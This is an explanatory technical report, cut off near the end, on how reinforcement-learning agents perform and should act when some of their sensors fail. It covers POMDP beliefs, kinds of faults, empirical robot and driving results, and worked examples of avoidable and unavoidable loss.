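# Reinforcement learning under sensor failure: how an agent can keep working when part of its observation is lost

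## What does it mean for an agent to lose part of its observation?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act in an environment that gives it rewards. It usually learns in a simulator where every sensor works all the time. Real sensors wear out, freeze at an old reading or lose power, and the agent then has to choose its actions using whatever readings still arrive. A sensor failure is the loss of one or more components of the agent's observation, either temporarily or permanently. Researchers need to work out how the agent should act after a failure, and also how it should act beforehand, because losing a sensor is much worse in some situations than in others.

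In *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust*, Peri, Pandit and colleagues describe a two-legged robot, Cassie, that loses the sensor in its left shin. Switching the robot off can be unsafe, because Cassie topples over if its motors lose power in the middle of a squat. The robot therefore has to keep walking without that sensor.

### The model with every sensor working

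The usual mathematical model of the agent's task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it with a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$, which gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$, which gives the expected reward for taking that action in that state. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, which is called the Markov property. For this to hold, a walking robot's state has to include the speeds of its joints as well as their angles, because the angles alone don't show whether a leg is swinging forward or back.

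Kaelbling, Littman and Moore give an example in their 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*. An agent in state 65 takes action 2, receives a reward of 7 and moves to state 15. There it takes action 1, receives a reward of −4 and returns to state 65. It takes action 2 again, but this time receives a reward of 5 and moves to state 44. The same action in the same state can therefore have different results, which the model allows as long as their probabilities do not change.

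The agent's policy, $\pi$, is the rule that turns its observations into actions. The rule can give either a single action or a probability for each action, $\pi(a\mid s)$. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, one run of the task from start to finish. For tasks with no natural end, researchers discount later rewards, multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At $\gamma=0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full amount. The discounted sum equals the undiscounted total the agent could expect if the run had a chance of $1-\gamma$ of ending at every step. The value of a state, $v^\pi(s)$, is the expected return from that state onward under policy $\pi$. The goal of training is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

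In an MDP, the agent always knows what state it is in, even when it is quite unsure what its actions will do. This condition is called full observation, and Kaelbling and colleagues describe it as having "complete and perfect perceptual abilities". A sensor failure breaks this condition, but the same actions still have the same effects and earn the same rewards.

### The mask

Suppose the state is a list of $d$ numbers, one for each thing the sensors measure. Stahlhofen, Hermes and colleagues (2026), in *Admissable*, write the failure set, the set of components that the agent loses together, as $u$, and define a mask $m_u$ that works on the state one component at a time:

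$$m_u(s)_i=s_i\ \text{ for every } i\notin u,\qquad m_u(s)_i=\bot\ \text{ for every } i\in u.$$

The symbol $\bot$ stands for "missing". If a robot's state is a position of 2.0, a speed of 0.0 and a tilt of −1.5, and the position sensor fails, the agent receives $(\bot,\,0.0,\,-1.5)$.

A neural network cannot take $\bot$ as an input, so in practice the mask writes a zero in its place. This zero is ambiguous because the robot's speed is also zero, and that zero is a real measurement. Stahlhofen and colleagues therefore append a failure indicator, a second list with a 1 for each missing component and a 0 for each working one. The network receives $(0,\,0,\,-1.5)$ together with $(1,\,0,\,0)$. Peri and colleagues do the same for joint sensors, but use 1 for present and 0 for absent. *When Sensors Fail* (Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues, 2026) applies the mask after rescaling each component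 to have an average of zero. A masked sensor then looks like a working sensor with an average reading, and only the indicator tells them apart.

A failure budget, $k$, limits how many components the agent may lose at once. The number of possible failure sets grows quickly with $k$. Stahlhofen and colleagues use several simulated robots, including the four-legged Ant, whose observation has 105 numbers. A budget of one gives 105 possible failure sets, and a budget of two adds 5,460 pairs. Their experiments use a budget of one and hold the failure set fixed for the whole episode.

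With states and actions that one can list, the value of a policy under a given mask satisfies

$$v_u^\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid m_u(s))\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,v_u^\pi(s')\Big].$$

The mask appears only in the policy. The agent chooses its action based on $m_u(s)$, but the environment's response depends on the true state $s$.

### Why a masked problem is a different kind of problem

Two states that differ only in the lost component now look identical to the agent, though they may call for different actions. The 1996 survey gives an example in which an agent wants to get from an office to the printer. On leaving the office, it is likely to end up in one of two stretches of hallway that look the same, but it should go east in one and west in the other. A policy that maps the current observation to a fixed action must be wrong in one of the two, and can leave the agent stuck there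 forever. The best policy without memory chooses at random, going east with probability $2-\sqrt{2}$, about 0.6, and west otherwise. To do better, the agent needs to remember how it got there.

Such problems are modeled as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It adds to the MDP a set of observations and an observation function, $O(s',a,o)$, which gives the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. A mask with a fixed failure set is a simple case, in which the observation in state $s'$ is $m_u(s')$ with probability 1. If sensors fail and recover at random, the hidden state can include their condition. *Missingness-MDPs* (2026) takes this approach, treating problems with missing components, whether from failed sensors or other causes, as a special case of a POMDP. Some masks do no harm, because the lost number can be worked out from the others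 or makes no difference to the best action.

What the agent can carry in place of the state is a belief: the probability distribution over states that follows from everything it has observed and done so far. After each action $a$ and observation $o$ it updates the old belief $b$ by Bayes' rule,

$$b'(s')=\frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_{s}T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)}.$$

The sum updates the old probabilities to account for the action, the factor $O$ reduces or zeroes the probability of states that fit badly with the new observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. Kaelbling and colleagues show that a correctly computed belief is a sufficient statistic, so the agent could learn nothing more about its current state from the full history. A POMDP is therefore an MDP whose states are beliefs. The difficulty is that there are infinitely many beliefs even when there are only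 a few underlying states.

In their example, four cells lie in a row, numbered 1 to 4 from west to east, and cell 3 is the goal. The agent can recognise the goal, but the other three cells look alike. A step east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves the agent west, and an agent that walks into an end wall stays where it is. At first the agent gives cells 1, 2 and 4 a probability of one third each. It steps east and does not see the goal. From cell 2 it would probably have reached the goal, so most of the probability that started there drops out, and the new belief is 0.10 for cell 1, 0.45 for cell 2 and 0.45 for cell 4. After a second step east, again with no goal in sight, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, so the agent is fairly sure that it is in cell 4, against the east wall.

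A sensor failure usually starts from a better position than that, because the agent knew its state a moment ago. Suppose the agent in the same corridor has a position sensor that reads "cell 1" and then fails. After one step east, the belief is 0.10 for cell 1 and 0.90 for cell 2. If a second step east also fails to reach the goal, the belief becomes 0.53 for cell 1 and 0.47 for cell 2, so the agent has gone from certainty to nearly even odds in two steps. The usefulness of the last good reading depends on how predictable the agent's movements are.

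### Kinds of sensor failure

The smallest loss is a single number, such as one joint angle. A failed camera removes an entire image, and Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) blank out all of a two-armed robot's visual input at once in *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*. Sensors can also fail together because they share a part, such as a power line or a communication bus. In the model of Vogt-Lowell and colleagues, each sensor has its own on-off switch, $z_i$, and each group of sensors has a shared switch, $y_j$, which represents the shared part. Sensor $i$ delivers a reading only if $z_i\cdot y_j=1$, so if the shared part fails, no sensor in the group delivers a reading.

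Engineers divide faults by duration into permanent, intermittent and transient. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) takes this division from ISO 26262, the safety standard for the electronics of road vehicles. Simulations of the non-permanent kinds often use a two-state chain, in which a working sensor fails with some fixed probability at each step and a failed one recovers with another. These two probabilities determine how often a sensor works and how long its outages last. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues let a group of sensors fail with probability 55% and recover with probability 90%. Each sensor then works about 61% of the time, but the average group outage lasts only 1.1 steps, so the missing readings usually return on the next step. One of the scenarios in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019) uses probabilities of 0.1% and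 0.5%. The sensor then works five sixths of the time, but an outage lasts 200 steps on average. An agent can fill a one-step gap with its previous reading, but during a 200-step outage it has to act without the sensor.

A failed sensor may go silent or keep reporting. *Tureis* (2026), on sensors in smart homes, separates fail-stop faults, in which the sensor shuts down, from faults in which it keeps sending wrong data. A stuck sensor repeats a fixed value $s$ from the time $\tau$ when the fault begins until it ends $\Delta$ steps later. A drifting sensor's readings move gradually away from the true value. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, include two faults in their test suite because they often see them in real systems: sensors that stick at their last value for a while, and sensors that drop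 out and leave the agent with a default value. In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (2023), the broken sensor gives either zeros or a constant 5, which is large for that input. Zero can be the more misleading of the two. In the traffic study, a dead lane sensor gives a queue length of zero, just as an empty road would, so a controller that treats the reading as correct has no reason to give that lane a green light.

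This is why it matters whether the agent is told that a sensor has failed. With a failure indicator, it can distinguish a zero caused by a dead sensor from a zero caused by an empty road. Peri and colleagues assume that another system has already detected the fault, and work only on what the robot does next. Without such a warning, an agent has to detect the failure as well as cope with it.

Failures also differ in what causes them. *Missingness-MDPs* borrows three classes from the statistics of missing data. A component is missing completely at random if its loss has nothing to do with the state, as when a connector shakes loose. It is in the confusingly named class "missing at random" if the chance of loss depends only on things the agent can still observe. It is missing not at random if the chance depends on what is hidden, as with a thermometer that cuts out when it gets too hot. In that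 last case the missing reading is itself evidence, and a correct belief should shift toward high temperatures. The mathematical guarantee in *When Sensors Fail* assumes that failures are independent of the state. Random hardware faults may roughly satisfy this assumption, but faults caused by the surroundings, such as a camera blinded by low sun, do not, because they are more likely in some states than in others.

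Alternatively, an adversary may pick the most damaging failure. The adversary may be a real attacker or a hypothetical one used to find the worst case. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* that an adversary does not fit into an ordinary POMDP, because the probabilities in a POMDP's observation function are fixed, while an adversary adapts its choice to the policy it faces. The natural goal against an adversary is the max-min objective, which is to choose the policy whose return under the worst failure is highest.

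### Losing one reading or disturbing them all

Most work on adversarial robustness addresses a different threat, taken from image recognition, in which an attacker changes every pixel of an image by an amount too small to see and the classifier gives a wrong answer. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, write the usual constraint as $\lVert x-x'\rVert_p\le\varepsilon$, where $x$ is the true observation, $x'$ is the false one, and $\varepsilon$ is a small budget. The most common norm, $\ell_\infty$, measures the largest change in any single component. Zhang and colleagues express the same idea in terms of states. In state $s$, the adversary may show the agent any state from a set $B(s)$ of its neighbours, while the true state stays the same. Their example is a car that plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS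 position and hits a wall.

An attacker with a budget of 0.05 may change the observation $(3.2,\,0.4,\,-1.1)$ to $(3.15,\,0.45,\,-1.15)$. Every component is then slightly wrong, but the observation still describes the situation fairly well. Masking the first component instead gives $(0,\,0.4,\,-1.1)$, which leaves two components exact but changes the first by 64 times the budget. A guarantee against the first kind of change therefore offers no protection against the second. Nor does the ability to cope with the loss of any one sensor protect a policy against small disturbances, since the policy has only ever had exact readings from the remaining sensors. The remedies also differ. Against small disturbances, Zhang and colleagues train the policy to act similarly in neighbouring states, which is sensible because such states tend to need similar actions. A mask, however, can make states indistinguishable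 even when they are far apart and need opposite actions.

Which threat is more realistic depends on the machine. Stahlhofen and colleagues call it debatable whether an attacker is more likely to shift all of a robot's readings slightly or to knock out the few it relies on most. They add that tiny changes were meant to escape human notice, and hardly anyone watches a robot's joint sensors. Their case for taking lost readings seriously seems even stronger for accidents, since a broken cable removes one reading and leaves the others exact. The exceptions are calibration errors and early drift, which make a reading slightly wrong and fit the small-disturbance model well enough.

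### The ledge example

We use a made-up problem for calculations. A robot has to get from a start to a goal by one of two routes. A ledge gives a return of 8, and a walled corridor, which is slower, gives 5. These are nominal returns, the expected returns when no sensor fails. The robot's position sensor may fail permanently, and the robot knows when it has failed.

Losing the sensor in the corridor does little harm, because the robot can feel its way along the walls and get a return of 4. If the sensor fails while the robot is still at the start, it takes the corridor the same way and also gets 4. On the ledge there is nothing to feel, so the robot cannot tell how near the edge it is. It falls half the time, for a return of −100, and otherwise reaches the goal for the usual 8. Its average return is $\tfrac12(-100)+\tfrac12(8)=-46$.

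| Route | No failure | Sensor fails at the start | Sensor fails on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge | 8 | 4, by the corridor instead | −46 on average |
| Corridor | 5 | 4 | 4 |

All figures are undiscounted total returns for the episode. The post-failure value of a state is the best expected return the robot can still get from there after the sensor fails: 4 at the start, 4 in the corridor and −46 on the ledge. The ledge is better by 3 if the sensor keeps working, but the corridor is better by 50 if it fails on the way. The robot has to choose its route while the sensor still works, and the example does not specify whether chance or an adversary determines if and when it fails.

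## How badly does a policy trained with all its sensors do when one drops out?

The policy often fails almost completely, even when the remaining sensors provide enough information for the task, though some policies perform nearly as well as before. Researchers test this by training a policy with every sensor working, then removing a sensor and running the policy again without further training. In this report, an "unprepared" policy is one trained without any sensor failures.

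### A racing car with two bad sensors

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, compared two drivers for a car in TORCS, a racing simulator. One was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning with 29 sensors. The other was a short program that a search algorithm produced by imitating the network. The program's rule for the accelerator uses only the engine speed (RPM) and the car's position across the track. The researchers made these two sensors return an empty reading 50% or 90% of the time, and measured how far each driver got before crashing.

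| Track | Chance of an empty reading | Neural network | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | 50% | 21 m | 1,976 m |
| CG-Speedway-1 | 90% | 17 m | 200 m |
| Aalborg | 50% | 71 m | 1,477 m |
| Aalborg | 90% | 20 m | 287 m |

With every sensor working, the network drove faster than the program, averaging 54 seconds a lap against 62 on CG-Speedway-1 and 1:50 against 2:39 on Aalborg. The sensor-failure test also seems to favour the network, because the researchers chose the two sensors the program depends on most and the network had 27 others, but the network still crashed within 71 metres.

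It is less clear why the program did so much better. It can look back over its last five readings, which might help when some are missing. But the accelerator rule that Verma and colleagues print depends almost entirely on the two latest readings, so memory is probably not the main reason. The program also drives more slowly and steers far more gently, which leaves more time to recover from a bad decision. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

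### Sensors that drop out or stick

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues made sensors drop out or stick in four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and walking with a two-legged robot, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. They varied the chance of a fault starting at each step from 1% to 70%, and the length of the fault from 1 to 50 steps. A sensor with a 10% chance at each step of starting a ten-step fault is out of action about half the time.

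Both kinds of fault clearly lowered the agents' final scores. The mildest setting, a 1% chance of a one-step fault, did little harm by itself. When the researchers combined it with mild delays, noise and other difficulties, one algorithm's score on the humanoid fell from 934 to 103. That drop can't be attributed to the sensor faults alone, but a real robot is likely to face several of these problems at once.

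These agents trained in the same faulty environment in which the researchers scored them, so their results show how much performance is lost even after training with the faults. An agent meeting the same faults for the first time would presumably do worse. The researchers did test finished policies on changes to the robot's body, such as a longer pole, and many of those policies failed completely.

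### Robot arms that lose a camera

Most of the recent measurements come from robot arms with cameras. Their policies learn by copying the actions in recorded demonstrations, without any reward, so the measurements are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. They are still relevant because these policies are also networks that turn observations into actions, and they were trained only on complete observations. However, these policies may be more fragile than ones that learned by trial and error, because they have seen few situations outside the demonstrations.

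In *Reinforcement Learning-Guided Retrieval with Soft Fusion for Robust Multimodal Imitation Learning*, Ismkhan and Bouchahcia (2026) tested policies on three groups of tasks from LIBERO, in which a simulated arm handles objects. One camera views the whole scene and another is mounted at the arm's hand, and they removed one at a time. Ordinary behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict the demonstrator's next action, succeeded 0% of the time in all six cases. The best result from any other existing method was 29.5%.

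The researchers' own method succeeded in 44% to 73% of attempts. It uses the remaining inputs to find similar demonstrations, fills in the missing camera's features from them, and replays recorded actions. It uses reinforcement learning only to choose among demonstrations. The researchers give no success rates with both cameras working, which is a serious gap because a score of 0% could partly reflect a policy that was weak to begin with. One of the methods that failed never got above 4%, even though it had been trained with missing inputs.

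*Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing baseline by testing π0.5 and GR00T, two large models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Either the scene camera or the wrist camera failed, and the model then received a black image or a repeated old frame from that camera. The models also received readings of the arm's position. The table gives success rates on one group of LIBERO tasks, with 150 attempts in each case and the fault present from the start.

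| Fault | π0.5 | GR00T |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| Scene camera black | 23.3% | 44.7% |
| Scene camera frozen | 2.7% | 7.3% |
| Wrist camera black | 21.3% | 8.0% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0.0% | 0.0% |

How much a fault hurts performance depends heavily on when it happens. When the wrist camera went black only after the gripper had closed, π0.5 succeeded 77.3% of the time instead of 21.3%. By then the arm had done the part of the task that most needs a close view.

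Success rates also don't measure how much damage a failing robot does. π0.5 pushed another object more than 2 cm out of place in 5.3% of attempts when the wrist camera was black from the start, and in 42.7% when the camera was frozen. A frozen image is dangerous because the robot's first movements are nearly right. For about 20 steps, its commands point in almost the same direction as they would with a working camera, but by steps 50 to 79 the two directions are almost unrelated.

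Suh and colleagues also ran ten trials per condition on a real arm that had to put a block in a bowl. The arm succeeded in all ten trials with both cameras working, in nine with the scene camera black and in five with it frozen. It never succeeded when the wrist camera was black or frozen. Ten trials are too few for precise rates, but the wrist camera was clearly important.

It is fairer to measure the loss only on tasks that the policy can do with all its sensors. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models*, built such a test from 900 simulated kitchen scenes. They run a policy with all its cameras and keep the scenes in which it succeeds. They then restart each scene from the same state with the same random seed, and cut off cameras after 30%, 45% or 60% of the time the policy had needed. The score is the share of these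 scenes in which the policy still succeeds. They found that losing the wrist camera can do more harm than losing both cameras that view the wider scene, so the number of sensors lost does not reliably predict the damage.

### Why a blank does so much damage

Training adjusts a network only on the inputs it receives. If every training image shows a lit table, nothing in training determines how the network should respond to a black image. The network still processes the black image as a picture, though one very unlike those it was trained on, and outputs an action.

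Suh and colleagues tested this by replacing the black image's embeddings, the lists of numbers a network computes from each image, with average embeddings from normal training images. With the scene camera lost, this raised π0.5's success rate from 22.7% to 64.7% without retraining. The averages carry no information about the current scene, so the 42-point gain came entirely from the averages being less unfamiliar to the model than a black image. The same replacement made GR00T worse, so an average is not a safe filler for every policy.

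Adding a failure indicator to a finished policy would not help either. If an input is always zero during training, the network's weights on it receive no learning signal and stay near their random starting values. The indicator would therefore have an arbitrary effect on the action when it switched to 1.

A policy sometimes does worse with more information. Both models did worse with frozen images than with black ones, even though a frozen frame shows where things were at the start, and an agent that knew the image was frozen could ignore it. Suh and colleagues also erased only the objects from the wrist camera's view. Success fell to 2.7% for π0.5 and 0% for GR00T, compared with 21.3% and 8.0% when the wrist image was completely black. The clear view of an empty table seems to have misled the models more than the black image did.

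There is a second cause. A policy may depend on one input even though another carries the same information. Suppose two sensors always agree, so that $x_1=x_2=x$, and the correct action is $x$. Consider a policy that computes

$$a=w_1x_1+w_2x_2.$$

The policy is perfect whenever $w_1+w_2=1$, so the weights $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.5,0.5)$ all do equally well in training with both sensors working. If $x=2$ and the first sensor fails and reads zero, the three policies give 0, 2 and 1. The second sensor still reads the correct answer, but only the policy with weights $(0,1)$ gives it.

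Some policies show signs of relying too heavily on a few features. When Suh and colleagues hid just the gripper's fingers from the wrist camera, the success rate of a version of π0.5 without readings of the arm's position fell to 25.3%. Hiding the fingers from the scene camera made little difference. In *See What Matters* (2026), a standard policy's success rate on long LIBERO tasks dropped to 18% when a black image replaced the main camera's view. A variant that uses far fewer image features still had high success rates without that camera, so the wrist camera must have shown enough to do the tasks. Stahlhofen and colleagues likewise suspect that their simulated walking robots overfit to a few features.

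### How much of the loss is avoidable

The drop in performance has two parts. Some of it is unavoidable, because the missing reading really was necessary and even the best possible policy would do worse without it. The rest is avoidable, because a better policy could have done more with what remained. Let $\pi_0$ be the unprepared policy, $u$ the failure set and $s_0$ the starting state. Then

$$\underbrace{v^{\pi_0}(s_0)-v_u^{\pi_0}(s_0)}_{\text{total loss}}=\underbrace{v^{\pi_0}(s_0)-\max_{\pi}v_u^{\pi}(s_0)}_{\text{unavoidable}}+\underbrace{\max_{\pi}v_u^{\pi}(s_0)-v_u^{\pi_0}(s_0)}_{\text{avoidable}},$$

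where the maximum is over all policies, including those with memory.

In the ledge example, suppose the position sensor fails at the start and an unprepared robot sets off along the ledge anyway. Its expected return falls from 8 to −46, a loss of 54. The best response was to take the corridor for a return of 4, so only 4 points of the loss were unavoidable and the other 50 came from responding badly. If the sensor fails when the robot is already on the ledge, no response can avoid any of the loss, because the best return it can still expect is −46.

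To tell how much of a policy's drop in performance comes from missing information and how much from the policy itself, we can compare it with another policy that copes with the same failure. The total drop alone is not enough, but the other policy's score gives a minimum for what was possible despite the failure. The TORCS program, for example, drove almost 2 km on CG-Speedway-1 with the same two sensors failing half the time, so missing information cannot explain why the network crashed after 21 metres.

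Suh and colleagues trained a version of π0.5 with the scene camera's image blacked out in 20% of the training samples. With that camera black, it succeeded 94.7% of the time, against 23.3% for the version trained without blackouts and 95.3% with both cameras working, so nearly all of the loss was avoidable. This result doesn't settle whether such training is enough in general. It helped less when the wrist camera froze, with success reaching only 30%.

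The avoidable part of the error can also be small. In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to control the shape of the hot plasma in a tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion device. In simulation, they removed 33 of its 114 magnetic sensors to match those broken on the real machine. A policy trained with every sensor kept the plasma's boundary within 4.0 cm of its target on average. A policy trained with those 33 sensors missing kept it within 3.4 cm, an improvement of only 0.6 cm. The difference may be small partly because the first policy received each missing sensor's average reading, which is a familiar value. Many of the sensors probably also overlap in what they measure.

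A policy trained with 10% of its sensors missing had an error of 5.4 cm, which was worse than the policy trained with all of them. Sorokin and colleagues attribute this to too little training with missing sensors, but that does not explain why a policy with no such training did better. They appear to have trained each version only once, so luck may account for the difference, and perhaps for the 0.6 cm as well.

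Other researchers train agents from scratch without a sensor, which puts an upper limit on the performance loss that is unavoidable without it. In *Investigating the Impact of Observation Space Design Choices* (2025), spacecraft agents given only position and velocity inspected all 99 required points more than 75% of the time, and otherwise missed one. In *Success in Humanoid Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observation* (2025), simulated humanoids without mass, inertia or force readings eventually outscored a baseline with full observation, although the baseline used a different training method. Removing velocity and force together made learning harder, because the remaining readings do not show how the body is moving. A poor score from such an agent is weaker evidence about the unavoidable loss than a good one, since longer training or a policy with memory might have done better.

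*Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery* (2025) describes another test, which is to replay a successful policy's recorded commands without the sensor. If the replay works, the agent did not need that sensor while acting, though it may have needed it to discover what to do. Ismkhan and Bouchahcia's method is similar. It chooses a movement from a single look through the surviving camera, carries it out without looking again, and still succeeds in 44% to 73% of attempts. Replay works only when the new scene closely resembles a recorded one.

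## How should an agent act once its sensors have failed?

A better policy could avoid some of the reward an agent loses after a sensor failure. The best policy depends on the environment, the rewards and the set of possible failures, not on how the agent is trained. We describe this policy for the case where the failure is permanent, the agent knows which sensors have failed, and it saw the full state until they failed.

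### The post-failure value

At the moment of failure, the agent still knows exactly which state $s$ it is in. By the Markov property, nothing that happened earlier helps it predict what comes next. The agent now faces a POMDP with a known starting state, and the best return it can still expect depends only on that state and on the failure set $u$. This is the post-failure value,

$$V_u(s)=\max_\pi v_u^\pi(s),$$

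where the maximum includes policies with memory.

$V_u(s)$ cannot be higher than the best return with every sensor working, because an agent with working sensors could always ignore some of them. The difference between the two is the return lost to a failure in state $s$. In the ledge example, this loss is 4 at the start, 1 in the corridor and 54 on the ledge. An adversary that picks the time of failure can exploit this variation between states.

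After the first step the agent usually has only a belief, so computing $V_u(s)$ requires the value of every belief $b$ it might reach:

$$V_u(b)=\max_a\Big[\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_o\Pr(o\mid a,b)\,V_u(b')\Big].$$

Here $b'$ is the new belief after action $a$ and observation $o$, and $V_u(s)$ is the value when $b$ gives state $s$ probability 1. Solving this equation exactly is often impractical. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) notes that finding the best policy for a POMDP is PSPACE-complete even when its probabilities are known, so it is at least as hard as every problem in the class NP. Knowing the first state doesn't help much, because the belief can spread out again within a few steps.

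### Working out the state from what remains

With a fixed failure set, the belief update from the general POMDP takes a simpler form:

$$b'(s')=\frac{\mathbf 1[m_u(s')=o]\,\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)}.$$

The factor $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 for states that match the surviving readings and 0 for all others. In the ledge example, if the robot touches a wall, the probability of every state on the ledge therefore drops to zero. Rewards also count as observations if the agent can see them, since a sudden penalty may reveal where the agent is.

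The surviving sensors can sometimes replace the lost one completely. A robot that has lost its position sensor but still measures its speed exactly can work out its position by adding up its movements since the last position reading. One that has lost its speed sensor can work out its speed by comparing successive positions.

If no sensor survives, the agent can only predict:

$$b'(s')=\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s).$$

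An agent that has lost all its sensors will receive no new observations, so it loses nothing by choosing all its future actions at the moment of failure. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) describes this extreme case, in which the agent carries out a fixed sequence of actions unconditionally. The best sequence maximises the expected rewards under the agent's predicted beliefs, but the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. With five actions available at each of ten steps, there are already about 9.8 million. If the agent can predict the effects of its actions perfectly, the best fixed sequence does as well as any policy that uses sensors.

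How well an agent can track its state without sensors depends on which part of the state it needs to know, as their office robot example shows. The robot moves around a loop of five locations, and every move succeeds. Mail arrives at the mailroom with probability 0.2 at each step and then stays there. If the robot loses all its sensors when there is no mail, it still knows exactly where it is after a full lap, but it knows only that there is a $1-0.8^5$, or 67%, chance that mail is waiting.

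### Why the last reading or the best guess can mislead

A simpler approach is to keep acting on the last good reading. To see what goes wrong, take a system whose state is a single number $x$, which the agent wants to keep near zero. At each step the state changes to

$$x'=ax+u+w,$$

where $u$ now stands for the agent's action and $w$ is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. If $a$ is greater than 1, the state moves away from zero by itself, like a pole tipping over. With a working sensor, the agent can choose $u=-ax$ and cancel everything except the noise.

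Suppose $a=1.2$ and the sensor fails when $x=1$. An agent that keeps using this reading applies $u=-1.2$ at every step. The average state goes from 1 to 0, then to −1.2, −2.6, −4.4 and −6.4. The first action was correct, but the later ones correct an error that is no longer there. An agent that updates its estimate applies −1.2 once and then nothing, so its average state stays at zero. Stale readings do harm even in a system that settles by itself. With $a=0.8$, an agent that repeats its first correction pushes the average state toward −4, although it was only 1 from the target when the sensor failed.

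Even an agent that updates its estimate can still choose badly if it treats the most likely state as certain. In a variant of the ledge example, the sensor fails at the start, while the robot is turning. The robot has a 70% chance of being lined up with the ledge and a 30% chance of being slightly off. If it takes the ledge, it gets 8 if it is lined up and falls for −100 if it is not, while the corridor gives 4 in both cases. An agent that assumes it is lined up takes the ledge, for an expected return of $0.7(8)+0.3(-100)=-24.4$, whereas one that uses the full belief takes the corridor and gets 4. With these rewards, the ledge is the better choice only if the chance of being off line is below 3.7%.

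Chen, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability*, use the following quantity to measure what an agent loses in one decision by not knowing its state:

$$\mathbb E_{s\sim b}\big[\max_a r(s,a)\big]-\max_a\mathbb E_{s\sim b}\big[r(s,a)\big].$$

In the first term the agent learns the state before it chooses, and in the second it has to choose first. If we treat the choice of route as a single decision, a robot that knew its alignment would average $0.7(8)+0.3(4)=6.8$. Without knowing its alignment, it can average at most 4, so the missing information lowers its average by 2.8. The robot that takes the ledge loses another 28.4 points because it ignores part of its belief. The loss from missing information is zero whenever one action is best in every state the agent considers possible, so uncertainty about the state does not always matter.

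An agent that treats its best guess as certain also has no reason to check it. An agent that uses its full belief may give up some reward to find out more, for example by walking to a wall to learn its own position.

A policy without memory generally does even worse, because it cannot even make a prediction from the last reading. Suppose a robot without sensors must take three steps forward and then turn left, and any other order fails. A memoryless policy receives the same input at every step, so it must use the same probabilities every time. If it steps forward with probability $p$ and otherwise turns left, it succeeds with probability $p^3(1-p)$, which is at most about 10.5%, whereas a fixed plan succeeds every time. Liu and colleagues note that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, so giving up memory doesn't make the problem easy to solve either.

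### How quickly the error grows

In the one-number system, the agent knows its own actions, so they affect the true state and its estimate equally. The error in the estimate therefore changes only through $a$ and the noise. Its variance after $n$ steps without a reading, $P_n$, starts at $P_0=0$ and follows

$$P_{n+1}=a^2P_n+1,\qquad P_n=\frac{a^{2n}-1}{a^2-1}\quad(a^2\neq1).$$

| Steps since the failure | Variance, $a=0.8$ | Variance, $a=1$ | Variance, $a=1.2$ |
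|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 11.8 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 10 | 85 |
| 20 | 2.8 | 20 | 3,338 |

For $a=0.8$, the variance never exceeds 2.8 because each error shrinks by a fifth at every step. For $a=1.2$, each error grows by a fifth instead, and after 20 steps the typical error is about 58.

No policy can avoid this, however well it is trained. The expected value of $x^2$ is the square of the agent's estimate plus $P_n$. The agent's actions can bring the estimate to zero but have no effect on $P_n$. If the reward is $-x^2$ and the discount factor is $\gamma=0.9$, the post-failure value for $a=0.8$ is $-x^2-21.2$, compared with $-x^2-9$ when the sensor works. The failure lowers the value by 12.2 wherever it happens, unlike in the ledge example. For $a=1.2$ the expected loss is infinite, because the variance grows faster than discounting shrinks it.

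A real machine hits a wall or falls over long before its error becomes infinite, and it may also be able to change its dynamics. The corridor in the ledge example is useful after a failure because its walls stop errors from growing. The best response to a failure may be to move quickly to a place or posture that limits errors in the same way, while the last reading is still accurate.

When some sensors survive, the limit depends on which ones. A linear system is "detectable" if any part of the state that the readings do not reveal dies away by itself. Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004) recall in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* that, when readings arrive without interruption, the variance of the estimation error settles at a finite value under this condition and a mild one on the noise. An engineer with a linear model of a machine could check detectability for each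 set of failed sensors before training anything.

### When readings still arrive some of the time

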